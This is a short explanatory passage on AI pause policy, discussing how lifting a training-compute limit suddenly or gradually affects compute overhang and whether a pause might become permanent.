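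How a pause ends matters as much as how much compute builds up. AI Impacts points out that a limit on training compute leads to a jump only if governments lift it suddenly or companies evade it. Governments could instead raise the limit gradually. Gan calculates that, after a year's delay, a company could follow its original path at the original speed with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. Holding the company to one-eighth would prevent the jump, but every later advance would arrive a year late.

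A pause might also never end. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to moratoria that were supposed to be temporary but became permanent, such as the ban on nuclear tests above ground. If an AI pause became permanent, accumulated compute would not help recover the lost progress unless the pause broke down.
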